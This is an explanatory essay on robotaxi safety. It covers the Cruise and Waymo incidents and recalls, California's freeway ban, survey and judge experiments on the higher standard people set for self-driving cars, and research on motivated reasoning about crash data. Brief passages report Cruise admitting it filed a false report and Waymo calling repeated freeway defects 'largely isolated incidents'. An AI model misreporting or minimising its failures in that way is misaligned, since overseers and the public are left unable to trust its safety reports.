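Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. Its chief executive and many other leaders left, and the company cut 24% of its staff. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service.

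Polls show no lasting damage to national opinion from the scandal. YouGov found Americans more favourable to driverless cars in late 2024 than in September 2023, the month before the crash. Support may have dropped and recovered in between, as some attitudes did in 2018.

### KitKat

On 27 October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and the story made international news. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. In December the *New York Times* published surveillance footage that showed a woman crouching beside the stationary car, trying to coax the cat out, before the car drove off.

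City supervisor Jackie Fielder responded to KitKat's death with a resolution asking the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. In the *Chronicle*'s poll of San Francisco voters the following year, far more people called the cars a good thing than reacted negatively. There is no matching poll from before KitKat's death, so we can't tell whether the death reduced support for Waymo.

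The death of one cat is almost no evidence of how often Waymo's cars hurt people, and human drivers run over cats too. But the footage raises the question of whether the cars can detect something alive underneath them before they move. The Cruise crash had raised the same question about a person. Waymo's injury figures can't answer it, because they don't count pets and people very rarely end up under a stationary car.

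### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off, leaving her with minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026). She had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting her. The company estimated, using its own computer model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy.

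That comparison assumes the human driver would also have approached at about 17 mph. A cautious driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, with double-parked cars and children around. Waymo's model therefore measures how well the car reacted, but not whether it was already going too fast. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. One collision can't show whether Waymo's cars generally drive too fast near schools, but investigators can check how the software sets their speed there, and what they find would apply to the whole fleet.

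### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In 2025 a news report showed a Waymo in Georgia driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and recorded the reason as "Media Reports" (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It told Waymo that the agency would look for similar cases.

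The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Austin's cases came from cameras mounted on the buses, which made them much closer to systematic data than the original news report was. But we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars had encountered.

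Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, saying its latest software had improved safety enough to make a suspension unnecessary.

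A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update, and Waymo had already installed the one for this recall between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions, so crash statistics alone gave it no reason to make a fix.

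The update didn't fully work. By January 2026 Austin's count of violations had reached 23, including some after the recall, and the NTSB had begun its own investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update was adequate, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the work was complete. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). A later update may have succeeded, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody catches it.

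YouGov's national surveys found about the same level of worry about self-driving cars in late 2024 and in May 2026, before and after KitKat's death, the Santa Monica collision and the school-bus recall. The surveys could have missed a short-lived drop in support, and good news about the cars could have offset the bad.

### Floods, construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo also recalled its cars in 2026 because of how they behaved around flooded roads. Their failures on freeways had larger consequences. In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancé were riding along Highway 101 when their Waymo drove through cones into a construction zone and sped up while a highway patrol officer pursued it. "We might have crashed in the car," Slade told ABC7 San Francisco (*Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, 2026).

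Slade's story describes one ride, but federal records described seven such cases on Bay Area roads in a single day that month. In some, the cars had driven past signs closing the ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled almost 4,000 cars in June, and resumed freeway service later in the year.

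Waymo's cars were then involved in another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Eleven similar failures within six weeks, after a recall for the same problem, are better evidence of a repeatable defect than of isolated incidents.

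Potter also describes the video that drew the most attention. On 6 November, highway patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo tried to pass them, and one officer swerved in front of it. The video circulated widely before the public learned of the ban. The DMV included the incident among its reasons for the ban, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the main reason was the repeated entry into construction zones, which had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents on 18 May.

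The ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other cities too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One was for a problem with closed freeway lanes that Waymo did not yet know how to fix. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. According to Rivers, each recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

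Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt on the closed freeways. That shows how little harm the defect has done so far, but eleven incidents without an injury are too few to show that the defect is safe. Even if one incursion in ten injured a worker, there would be about a 31% chance of no injuries in eleven incursions. Waymo's injury figures don't help either, because they exclude freeways.

California restricted Waymo much less than it had restricted Cruise. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with a human behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, it must show that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. The state had not turned against the technology in general. The rules it had approved on 28 April tightened oversight and enforcement but also opened its roads to self-driving trucks, as announced in the California DMV's *New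 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

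## Why are machines held to a higher standard than human drivers?

California removed Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after they repeatedly drove into closed lanes, although nobody had been hurt in those incidents. It does not ban all human drivers when some of them do the same. Some of that difference is justified because Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one can appear in the others. But in surveys and experiments, people demand more of a self-driving car than of a human driver even when researchers describe the two as equally safe.

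### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people from a YouGov sample imagined ordering a ride from Uber or Lyft. Half chose the lowest level of safety they would accept from a self-driving car, and half from a human driver. The scale ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

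The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of self-driving cars.

This doesn't prove that most of them overrated themselves. A few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate, so most drivers can be safer than average. The scale also gave people no way to say they drove worse than average. A second study, of 896 people, avoided both problems by asking what share of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so half of the respondents placed themselves in about the safest quarter of drivers.

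In both studies, people were generally less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver, though in the first study the difference was clear only at high levels of safety. At the lowest level the pattern reversed, perhaps because a few enthusiasts would ride in a self-driving car almost regardless of its safety. In the second study, 19 people would accept a self-driving car that ranked in the bottom 1% of drivers for safety, but only one would accept a human driver ranked that low.

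Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, measured the standard less directly. They showed 1,048 people in South Korea and China a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked how acceptable each one was. Some participants judged these risks for human-driven cars and others for self-driving cars. The researchers then calculated how common each kind of harm could be before a given share of people stopped accepting it. Dividing the result for human-driven cars by the result for self-driving cars shows how many times safer the self-driving cars would have to be:

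| Kind of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the last row by saying that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Each participant judged only one kind of car, so none of them asked for that ratio. Existing traffic fails the standard that people set for human drivers. Half of the Koreans would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but the real death rate was more than eight times higher. People keep using roads that they call unacceptably dangerous, so the ratios are more informative than the thresholds.

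By these measures, many people should already accept Waymo's cars in town. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, a bigger advantage than participants in either country required for injuries. It is also a bigger reduction than the 66% that the median American claimed for their own driving. Yet most of the Americans YouGov polled in May 2026 thought they were safer driving themselves. Either most people don't know or believe Waymo's figures, or the thresholds they give in surveys don't describe how they decide.

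### Do people judge the same crash more harshly?

Courts will decide what many self-driving crashes cost, so *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) tested 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building made the road seem clear. In one version a person was driving, and in the other the taxi drove itself. The same company owned the taxi in both, and the judges also read that human-driven and self-driving cars had similar accident rates.

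In the first experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and the pedestrian, who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. If they put more than half of it on her, she would receive nothing. In the second, the company accepted full liability, and 436 judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering.

| | Self-driving taxi | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
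| Judges who gave the taxi at least half of the fault | 67% | 51% |
| Average award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 6% | 13% |

The difference in fault is easier to defend. Sudden glare can dazzle any driver, but a sensor that fails in glare may have a flaw that engineers should have found in testing. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that judges might reasonably see these as different kinds of mistake.

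The higher awards against the self-driving taxi are harder to justify, because the same injury hurts as much whether a person or a computer was driving. But the evidence for this difference is also weaker. The medians were equal, so the difference came from awards at the extremes, and about a fifth of the judges did not name a sum. Among judges who gave their party, Republicans awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human driver, while Democrats awarded similar amounts in both cases. The groups were small, so the party difference may not be reliable.

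The human driver's name also seemed to matter. Judges gave 47% of the fault to a driver called Bonnie and 39% to one called Brad. Bonnie's share did not differ significantly from the self-driving taxi's.

*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, *Transportation Research Part A*, 2026) compared blame in three British experiments. Participants read about nine situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an ambulance stuck in traffic. The driver was either a human professional or an autonomous system, each with an "impeccable safety record". After each story, participants rated how much the driver was to blame, from 0 to 10.

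- In the first experiment, with 129 people, the car legally crossed a broken line in the middle of the road. Participants blamed the machine more than the human in emergencies, but not in calmer situations.
- In the second, with 152 people, the car illegally crossed a solid double line. The machine received more blame overall, at 4.5 compared with 3.9 for the human.
- In the third, with 171 people, the car obeyed the law and stayed in its lane. The researchers expected people to blame the machine less than the human for following the rules, but they blamed it more.

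A company therefore can't avoid the extra blame just by programming its cars to obey every rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to react faster and more precisely in an emergency, which would explain the first result.

The outcome affected blame much more than the type of driver did. In the second experiment, average blame was 5.5 when the manoeuvre ended in a collision and 2.9 when it ended in a near miss, a gap nearly four times as large as the one between machine and human. The type of driver affected trust more than it affected blame, with trust at 3.9 for the machine and 6.2 for the human.

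Most other studies have had similar results. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes experiments by Liu and Du on partly automated cars, in which participants thought a victim deserved more compensation if the automation had caused the crash than if the driver had. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving simulator study in which people blamed the automation for a crash that another car had clearly caused. That reaction could hurt Waymo, since other drivers cause many of the crashes its cars are in.

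However, when a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the human more. In an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, participants blamed the machine more in five out of six accidents. They may have blamed the human more in the sixth because a person could have seen the danger coming.

### What explains the higher standard?

This pattern is called *algorithm aversion*, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, but the name doesn't explain it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularized the term with experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecaster. One widely seen robotaxi mistake could have a similar effect. But Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a review that found people preferred algorithms for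 some tasks, such as estimating quantities by eye.

Some participants may not believe that the car is as safe as the researchers say. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car. Lower trust in its driving explained the difference, but fear and dread did not. A student who doubts the car's stated safety may be applying the same standard to both drivers but estimating a higher risk for the car. That would be a factual disagreement, which better evidence could settle.

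People who overrate their own driving might also expect too much of a machine. Shariff and colleagues tested this in their third study by telling about half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly consider themselves better than average, with driving as one example. The explanation lowered people's ratings of their own driving, at least briefly. On average, those who had read it said they were safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% for those who had not. They also demanded less of a human driver, but the researchers found no clear change in what they demanded of a self-driving car.

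Overrating one's own driving is therefore probably not a major cause of the higher standard. People who rate themselves highly do demand more of the cars, but this could be partly because some people choose high numbers on any scale. Most of the Chinese students had no driving experience, and they still accepted less risk from the self-driving car. However, Shariff and colleagues recruited their participants on 22 May 2018, only two months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. At another time, people might have been more willing to lower their demands.

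Losing control can explain why drivers are reluctant to let a car drive itself. It explains less well why they prefer a human taxi driver, because a passenger doesn't steer in either case. A passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, though, which may give some feeling of control. YouGov also found that distrust of driverless cars was only somewhat lower when it asked respondents to compare them with an average person's driving instead of their own.

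The effect doesn't require distrust of companies either, since the judges were harsher on the self-driving taxi than on the human-driven one even though the same company owned both. They may still have blamed whoever wrote the software. Research on corporations in general is mixed. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite one study in which mock jurors held companies liable for more than individuals for the same conduct, and another in which organisations received less blame for technological failures than for human ones.

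A company can make this worse by promising safety. *Betrayal aversion* is a particularly strong reaction to harm caused by something supposed to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people wanted a company to pay more in punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. Shariff's team suggests that the industry should talk less about safety and more about convenience. That might reduce the sense of betrayal after a crash, but it would leave the public less informed about the main argument for the cars.

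### What does the higher standard cost?

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that the double standard kills people by slowing the adoption of safer cars. He describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but some also sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which came in faster than the staff could answer. Videos of the stalled cars spread to social media and the incident made the local news, although none of the cars crashed and Waymo later said they had got through more than 7,000 dark intersections. Slotkin adds that crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, and that the news did not cover those deaths.

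The contrast exaggerates what was at stake that day, because human drivers cover far more miles than Waymo's cars. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's current 4 million miles a week would be involved in about one death every five months. Stopping Waymo for a week would therefore lead to very few additional deaths, even if its cars never killed anyone. By Waymo's own benchmark, there would be about 12 more injury crashes, assuming people drove the same miles themselves.

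Slotkin's argument is much stronger over decades, because a strict standard now could delay growth in the cars' use. Kalra and Groves estimated how many deaths such a delay could cause in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for the RAND Corporation. They compared a policy of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

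RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First sold to the public | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when introduced | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-introduction scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Few people use them while they are only slightly safer, so most of the lives saved must come later. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction saves thousands of lives over 15 years, but possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Early introduction helps mainly because millions of people have already switched by the time the cars become very safe.

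The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a strict standard delays the cars by 20 years. The model assumes that the cars improve faster when more people use them, so keeping them off the market slows their improvement. Waymo's experience suggests that mass adoption may not be necessary. Its researchers found about 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million driverless miles, so its cars seem to have passed the 75% mark for injuries while the fleet was still small. But the company could only show this by driving those miles on public roads, so a regulator who demanded proof before allowing any driverless cars would never have received it.

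The model also can't tell us how the public would react to early crashes. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could "grind the industry to a halt", and said the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The survey by Shariff and colleagues supports that caution, since a regulator can allow a car that is 10% safer but can't make the other 89% of people ride in it. (Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

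The choice between cars that are 10% safer and cars that are 90% safer is largely out of date for Waymo on city streets, because its injury record there is already close to the stricter standard. The choice still matters for companies that have not published enough data to show how safe their cars are.

Critics also object to treating human drivers as the only alternative. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticises putting hopes for road safety, and more than $100 billion, into self-driving cars. Cities do have other options. Slotkin mentions that Helsinki, which had gradually lowered its speed limits over decades, went a full year without a road death. This is a good reason not to neglect street design while waiting for the technology, but a weaker reason to keep safer taxis off the road, since a city can both lower speed limits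 and allow robotaxis.

### Is it enough to be safer than average?

Engineers say that a self-driving car has a *positive risk balance* if its overall risk is lower than that of human driving. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman calls this a minimum requirement and predicts that it will not win over the public, because people will ask after each serious crash whether they would have avoided it. If they think "I would never have made that mistake", the company will lose their support even if its cars are safer on average.

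Koopman imagines self-driving cars reducing American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, all of them horrific deaths that no human driver would have caused. These deaths would plausibly cause outrage, but refusing the cars because of it would mean accepting 40,000 deaths a year to avoid 40 that seem worse. Koopman doesn't recommend refusing them, and says one could perhaps argue that the benefit would justify the cars.

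If self-driving cars cause less harm overall, a bizarre crash doesn't justify preferring human drivers, though the fault behind it still needs fixing.

Whether the average driver is the right comparison depends on who is making it. Someone whose crash rate is 40% below average is right to demand a higher standard, because switching to a car only 10% safer than average would increase their risk by half (0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5). For a pedestrian, the average is the relevant comparison, because they are exposed to all the drivers on the road, including drunk and distracted ones. A regulator should ask which trips the cars replace, because a robotaxi that replaces a drunk driver prevents more harm than one that replaces a careful taxi driver, and one that replaces a bus journey might prevent none.

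Koopman also has objections that don't depend on public opinion. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he wrote with William Widen, lists complications that a comparison of overall risk leaves out, including negligence, fairness and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

**Shared software faults.** A bad software update could affect a whole fleet on the same day. Suppose that human drivers would cause 100 deaths in a city over ten years. A robotaxi fleet would cause 20 in normal operation, with a 5% chance of a software failure that kills another 400. The expected total is

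20 + 0.05 × 400 = 40 deaths.

The fleet is still much safer than the human drivers, but its record will probably make it look twice as safe as it is, because there is a 95% chance that the failure never happens and the city counts only 20 deaths. The possibility of a shared fault is therefore a good reason to distrust a short record, but it is a much weaker objection if the total already includes rare disasters. A city could still reasonably pay something to avoid 400 deaths at once, because a disaster of that size would overwhelm its hospitals. Shared software also lets a company correct every car with one update, although Waymo's first school-bus update shows that this doesn't always work.

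**Risk to people who did not agree to it.** Total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose that human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while self-driving cars would kill 25 and 30 over the same miles. Total deaths fall from 100 to 55, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Pedestrians could fairly object to bearing more risk so that passengers are safer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends taking such shifts in risk into account when setting a safety target.

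This objection can hold even when the total falls, but there is little sign that it applies to pedestrians and cyclists around Waymo's cars. Slotkin cites company figures showing 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 84% fewer cyclist crashes than for human drivers. Smaller groups, such as construction workers on freeways or children getting off school buses, could still be worse off without much effect on those figures. Nobody has published rates that would show whether either of these groups is worse off.

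Lack of consent is a less persuasive reason on its own. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. If self-driving cars reduce the risk to every group, keeping them off the road would force people to accept a greater risk.

**Unclear accountability.** When a human driver kills someone, police can investigate the driver and a court can punish them. Slotkin argues that people also need someone to forgive, and that they have no one to forgive when a machine makes the error. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors could charge the safety driver, but a driverless taxi doesn't have one.

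This reason is entirely valid, because a good average doesn't excuse negligence. Thirty years without a crash wouldn't excuse a driver who hit a child while texting. A company with a low crash rate should likewise have to pay for the harm it causes, fix known faults and report crashes honestly. These duties justify regulating how companies behave, and can justify suspending one that hides what happened, but they don't justify keeping a safer car off the road when its operator meets them.

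Rachlinski and Wistrich worry that judges will impose so much liability on companies that they delay a life-saving technology, and note that Germany doubled its maximum liability when it legalised automated cars. But a much safer fleet can pay less overall even if courts award more per claim. In Waymo's study with Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. If each claim cost twice as much as a human driver's, Waymo would still pay only 16% as much per mile. The average claim would have to cost about twelve times as much before Waymo paid as much as human drivers.

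## Do people read the same safety data differently depending on what they want to be true?

*Motivated reasoning* means handling evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. *The case for motivated reasoning*, an influential research review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguishes it from reasoning aimed only at being right. People with an *accuracy goal* use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the problem, while people with a *directional goal* use those most likely to produce the answer they want.

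Kunda argued that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable. Someone who owns Tesla shares can't deny that a fatal crash happened, but can point out that the driver wasn't watching the road, or that Tesla has since replaced the software. A taxi driver who fears for his job can object that Waymo produced its injury figures itself and that its cars rarely drive in snow. Such reasons are often true, which makes them useful to people who would have looked for a reason anyway.

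Motivated reasoning depends on what a person wants to be true, whereas the availability heuristic depends on what comes to mind, so the two can have opposite effects. If an enthusiast watches every robotaxi crash video she can find, availability should make her think crashes are common, because she can recall so many. Motivated reasoning would lead her to find an excuse for the car in each one. A fairer sample of events should correct an error caused by availability, but someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion can explain away that sample too.

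### An experiment with self-driving cars

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether attitudes affect how people read safety data. They recruited 2,464 German adults and first asked them about AI, including how useful they thought it was, whether they thought it made many errors and whether they found it sinister. The participants then read about a fictitious study of two new types of vehicle on public roads. It counted the test drives with a safety-critical incident, meaning a technical failure that put lives at risk. One version had these results:

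| | Drives without an incident | Drives with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 223 | 75 |
| Self-driving cars | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say which type was more reliable. The answer depends on the share of drives that had an incident:

- Conventional cars: 75 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75 ÷ 298 = 25.2%
- Self-driving cars: 21 ÷ (107 + 21) = 21 ÷ 128 = 16.4%

The self-driving cars were therefore more reliable, with about 35% fewer incidents per drive. People can easily get this wrong because the conventional cars completed more than twice as many drives without an incident.

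Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so that the conventional cars were more reliable. If people simply struggle with ratios, the swap should not change how many answer wrongly, but if they favour one kind of car, more of them should answer correctly when that car is the more reliable one.

The remaining participants saw one of the same two tables, but with the vehicles labelled "Automobile A" and "Automobile B". This neutral version controls for the possibility that people who dislike AI are just worse at reading tables. If they were, they would also do worse when the table didn't mention self-driving cars.

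When the data had its real labels, people were more likely to choose the correct answer if it suited their attitude to AI than if it didn't. Their attitudes made no difference to how often they were right when the labels were neutral.

Hemesath and Tepe say the effect for cars is about as strong as one they had found among 1,692 other Germans, who compared clerks with an AI system at processing parking permits. In that study, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, while those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. People at the two extremes therefore differed by roughly 40 points after seeing the same four numbers. The effect on someone with mild views would be much smaller.

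People's views on regulation mattered less. Those who wanted the state to regulate AI more strictly read the car data only slightly differently from those who didn't. Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about even that result. They also found no substantial difference by political ideology.

On average, 66% of answers about the cars were correct, but this probably overstates how many people worked out the rates. Because the less reliable vehicle also made more drives, someone who ignored the number of drives and compared 75 incidents with 21 would still have picked the right car in every version of the table. Counting robotaxi crashes without considering how many miles the cars drove is the same mistake.

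The fictitious study was also rather small. If the two types of car were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. A participant could reasonably have thought the results too weak to change their mind about self-driving cars.

### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

The design comes from American research on gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with the same four numbers, for cities with and without gun control, and describes the common error of comparing 223 with 107 and ignoring the other two.

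In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave such tables to 1,111 American adults. Some participants read about a new skin cream, and others about cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Overall, 59% gave the wrong answer.

The researchers also tested the participants' *numeracy*, their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Surprisingly, politics made a bigger difference among people with high numeracy. Those whose politics suited the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to choose it than those whose politics it contradicted, compared with 25 points among people with low numeracy.

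To explain this, Kahan and colleagues argued that numeracy helps people mainly when it leads to an answer they want. People who look at the table quickly tend to get the wrong answer. Those who like that answer stop there, however good they are with numbers. Those who dislike it have a reason to look again, but only the more numerate ones are likely to find the mistake.

If the same were true of self-driving cars, engineers and statisticians would be the most divided over Waymo's crash rates, and teaching the public to calculate rates could deepen the disagreement. But the 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points, so even the original data were compatible with a much smaller effect.

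Later studies have mostly failed to find that more numerate people are more biased towards their own side. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with a method and analysis fixed in advance. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, say that a recent preregistered replication did not support the pattern, though others have counted the results of Persson's team as mixed. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people were biased towards their own side, but did not find that numerate people were more biased.

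Kahan's side disputed some of these failures. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's website, questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters also argued that a proper test needed a large sample that represented ordinary Americans.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran such a test with 2,355 Americans in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the sample would be representative enough. The test covered five divisive topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and numeracy helped them by almost exactly the same amount whether or not it did.

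On gun control alone, the pattern was closer to the reverse of the original finding. Politics made a difference of 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people, although the gap between these effects was not statistically significant. The experiments in *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also fail to support the original finding. More numerate people were less biased on one measure, and the result on the other was inconclusive.

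People therefore seem prone to misreading unwelcome data, but skill with numbers probably doesn't make this worse. Nobody appears to have tested this with crash data for self-driving cars. If the result carries over to that data, people who can calculate a crash rate should be better at judging the cars' safety, whatever they hope to find.

### When is it reasonable to doubt unwelcome evidence?

These experiments share the weakness that people who want something to be true usually also believe it. Germans who dislike AI probably also expect it to perform badly. If they distrust a table in which self-driving cars do well, the cause could be that expectation rather than the dislike. It is often rational to doubt evidence that conflicts with what one has good reason to believe, as when an adult steps on a bathroom scale, reads 20 kilograms and suspects the scale is wrong.

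Druckman and McGrath raised this objection in 2019 about research on climate change. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made a similar point about numeracy, suggesting that people who reason well may rely more on their prior beliefs, which could look like party loyalty.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the objection precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

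The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a company reports that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. An optimist already thought there was a 60% chance that the cars were safer (odds of 1.5 to 1). She trusts the company and thinks it would be nine times as likely to publish such a report if the cars were safer than if they were not. A sceptic thought the chance was 20% (odds of 0.25 to 1). He suspects the company would find a flattering comparison either way, so for him the ratio is only 1.5.

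- Optimist: 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, or a 93% chance
- Sceptic: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 to 1, or a 27% chance

Both readers have become more confident that the cars are safer, but the gap in their confidence has grown from 40 points to 66. Two people can therefore disagree more after reading the same report, without any motivated reasoning, if one trusts its source more than the other does.

Maguire and colleagues found clear signs that expectations alone can distort how people read a table. In October 2020, they showed 1,500 Americans fictitious data about COVID-19. One table compared how often COVID patients and flu patients had a dry cough, and it came in two versions with opposite results. Averaged over both versions, 86% of participants said the cough was more common with COVID. Hardly anyone could have wanted this to be true, but many people had presumably heard that it was. Republicans and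 Democrats were divided over masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, but they read the tables on those topics about equally well.

The German experiment can't rule out the same explanation. Its questions about AI covered both feelings, such as finding AI sinister, and expectations, such as thinking that it makes errors. Participants also had to say which type of vehicle they *thought* was more reliable, based on the information given, so some may have answered about real cars instead of the ones in the table. Hemesath and Tepe accept that people may treat such a table as a signal of uncertain quality, and suggest varying its stated source. If people answered differently when the table was attributed to an independent institute than when it was attributed to a partisan think tank, trust in the source would be part of the explanation.

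The experiment therefore shows that people misread safety data that conflict with their attitudes, but it doesn't show how much of the misreading comes from what they want to be true.

But prior beliefs probably don't explain the whole effect of politics. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what participants already believed about each topic, the effect fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs may explain some of the remaining effect, because survey questions measure them imperfectly.

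Distrusting a table is different from misreading it. A sceptic can accept that the table shows self-driving cars doing better in a test and still doubt the test. But someone who says the table shows conventional cars doing better has misread it, however good their reasons for doubting self-driving cars in general.

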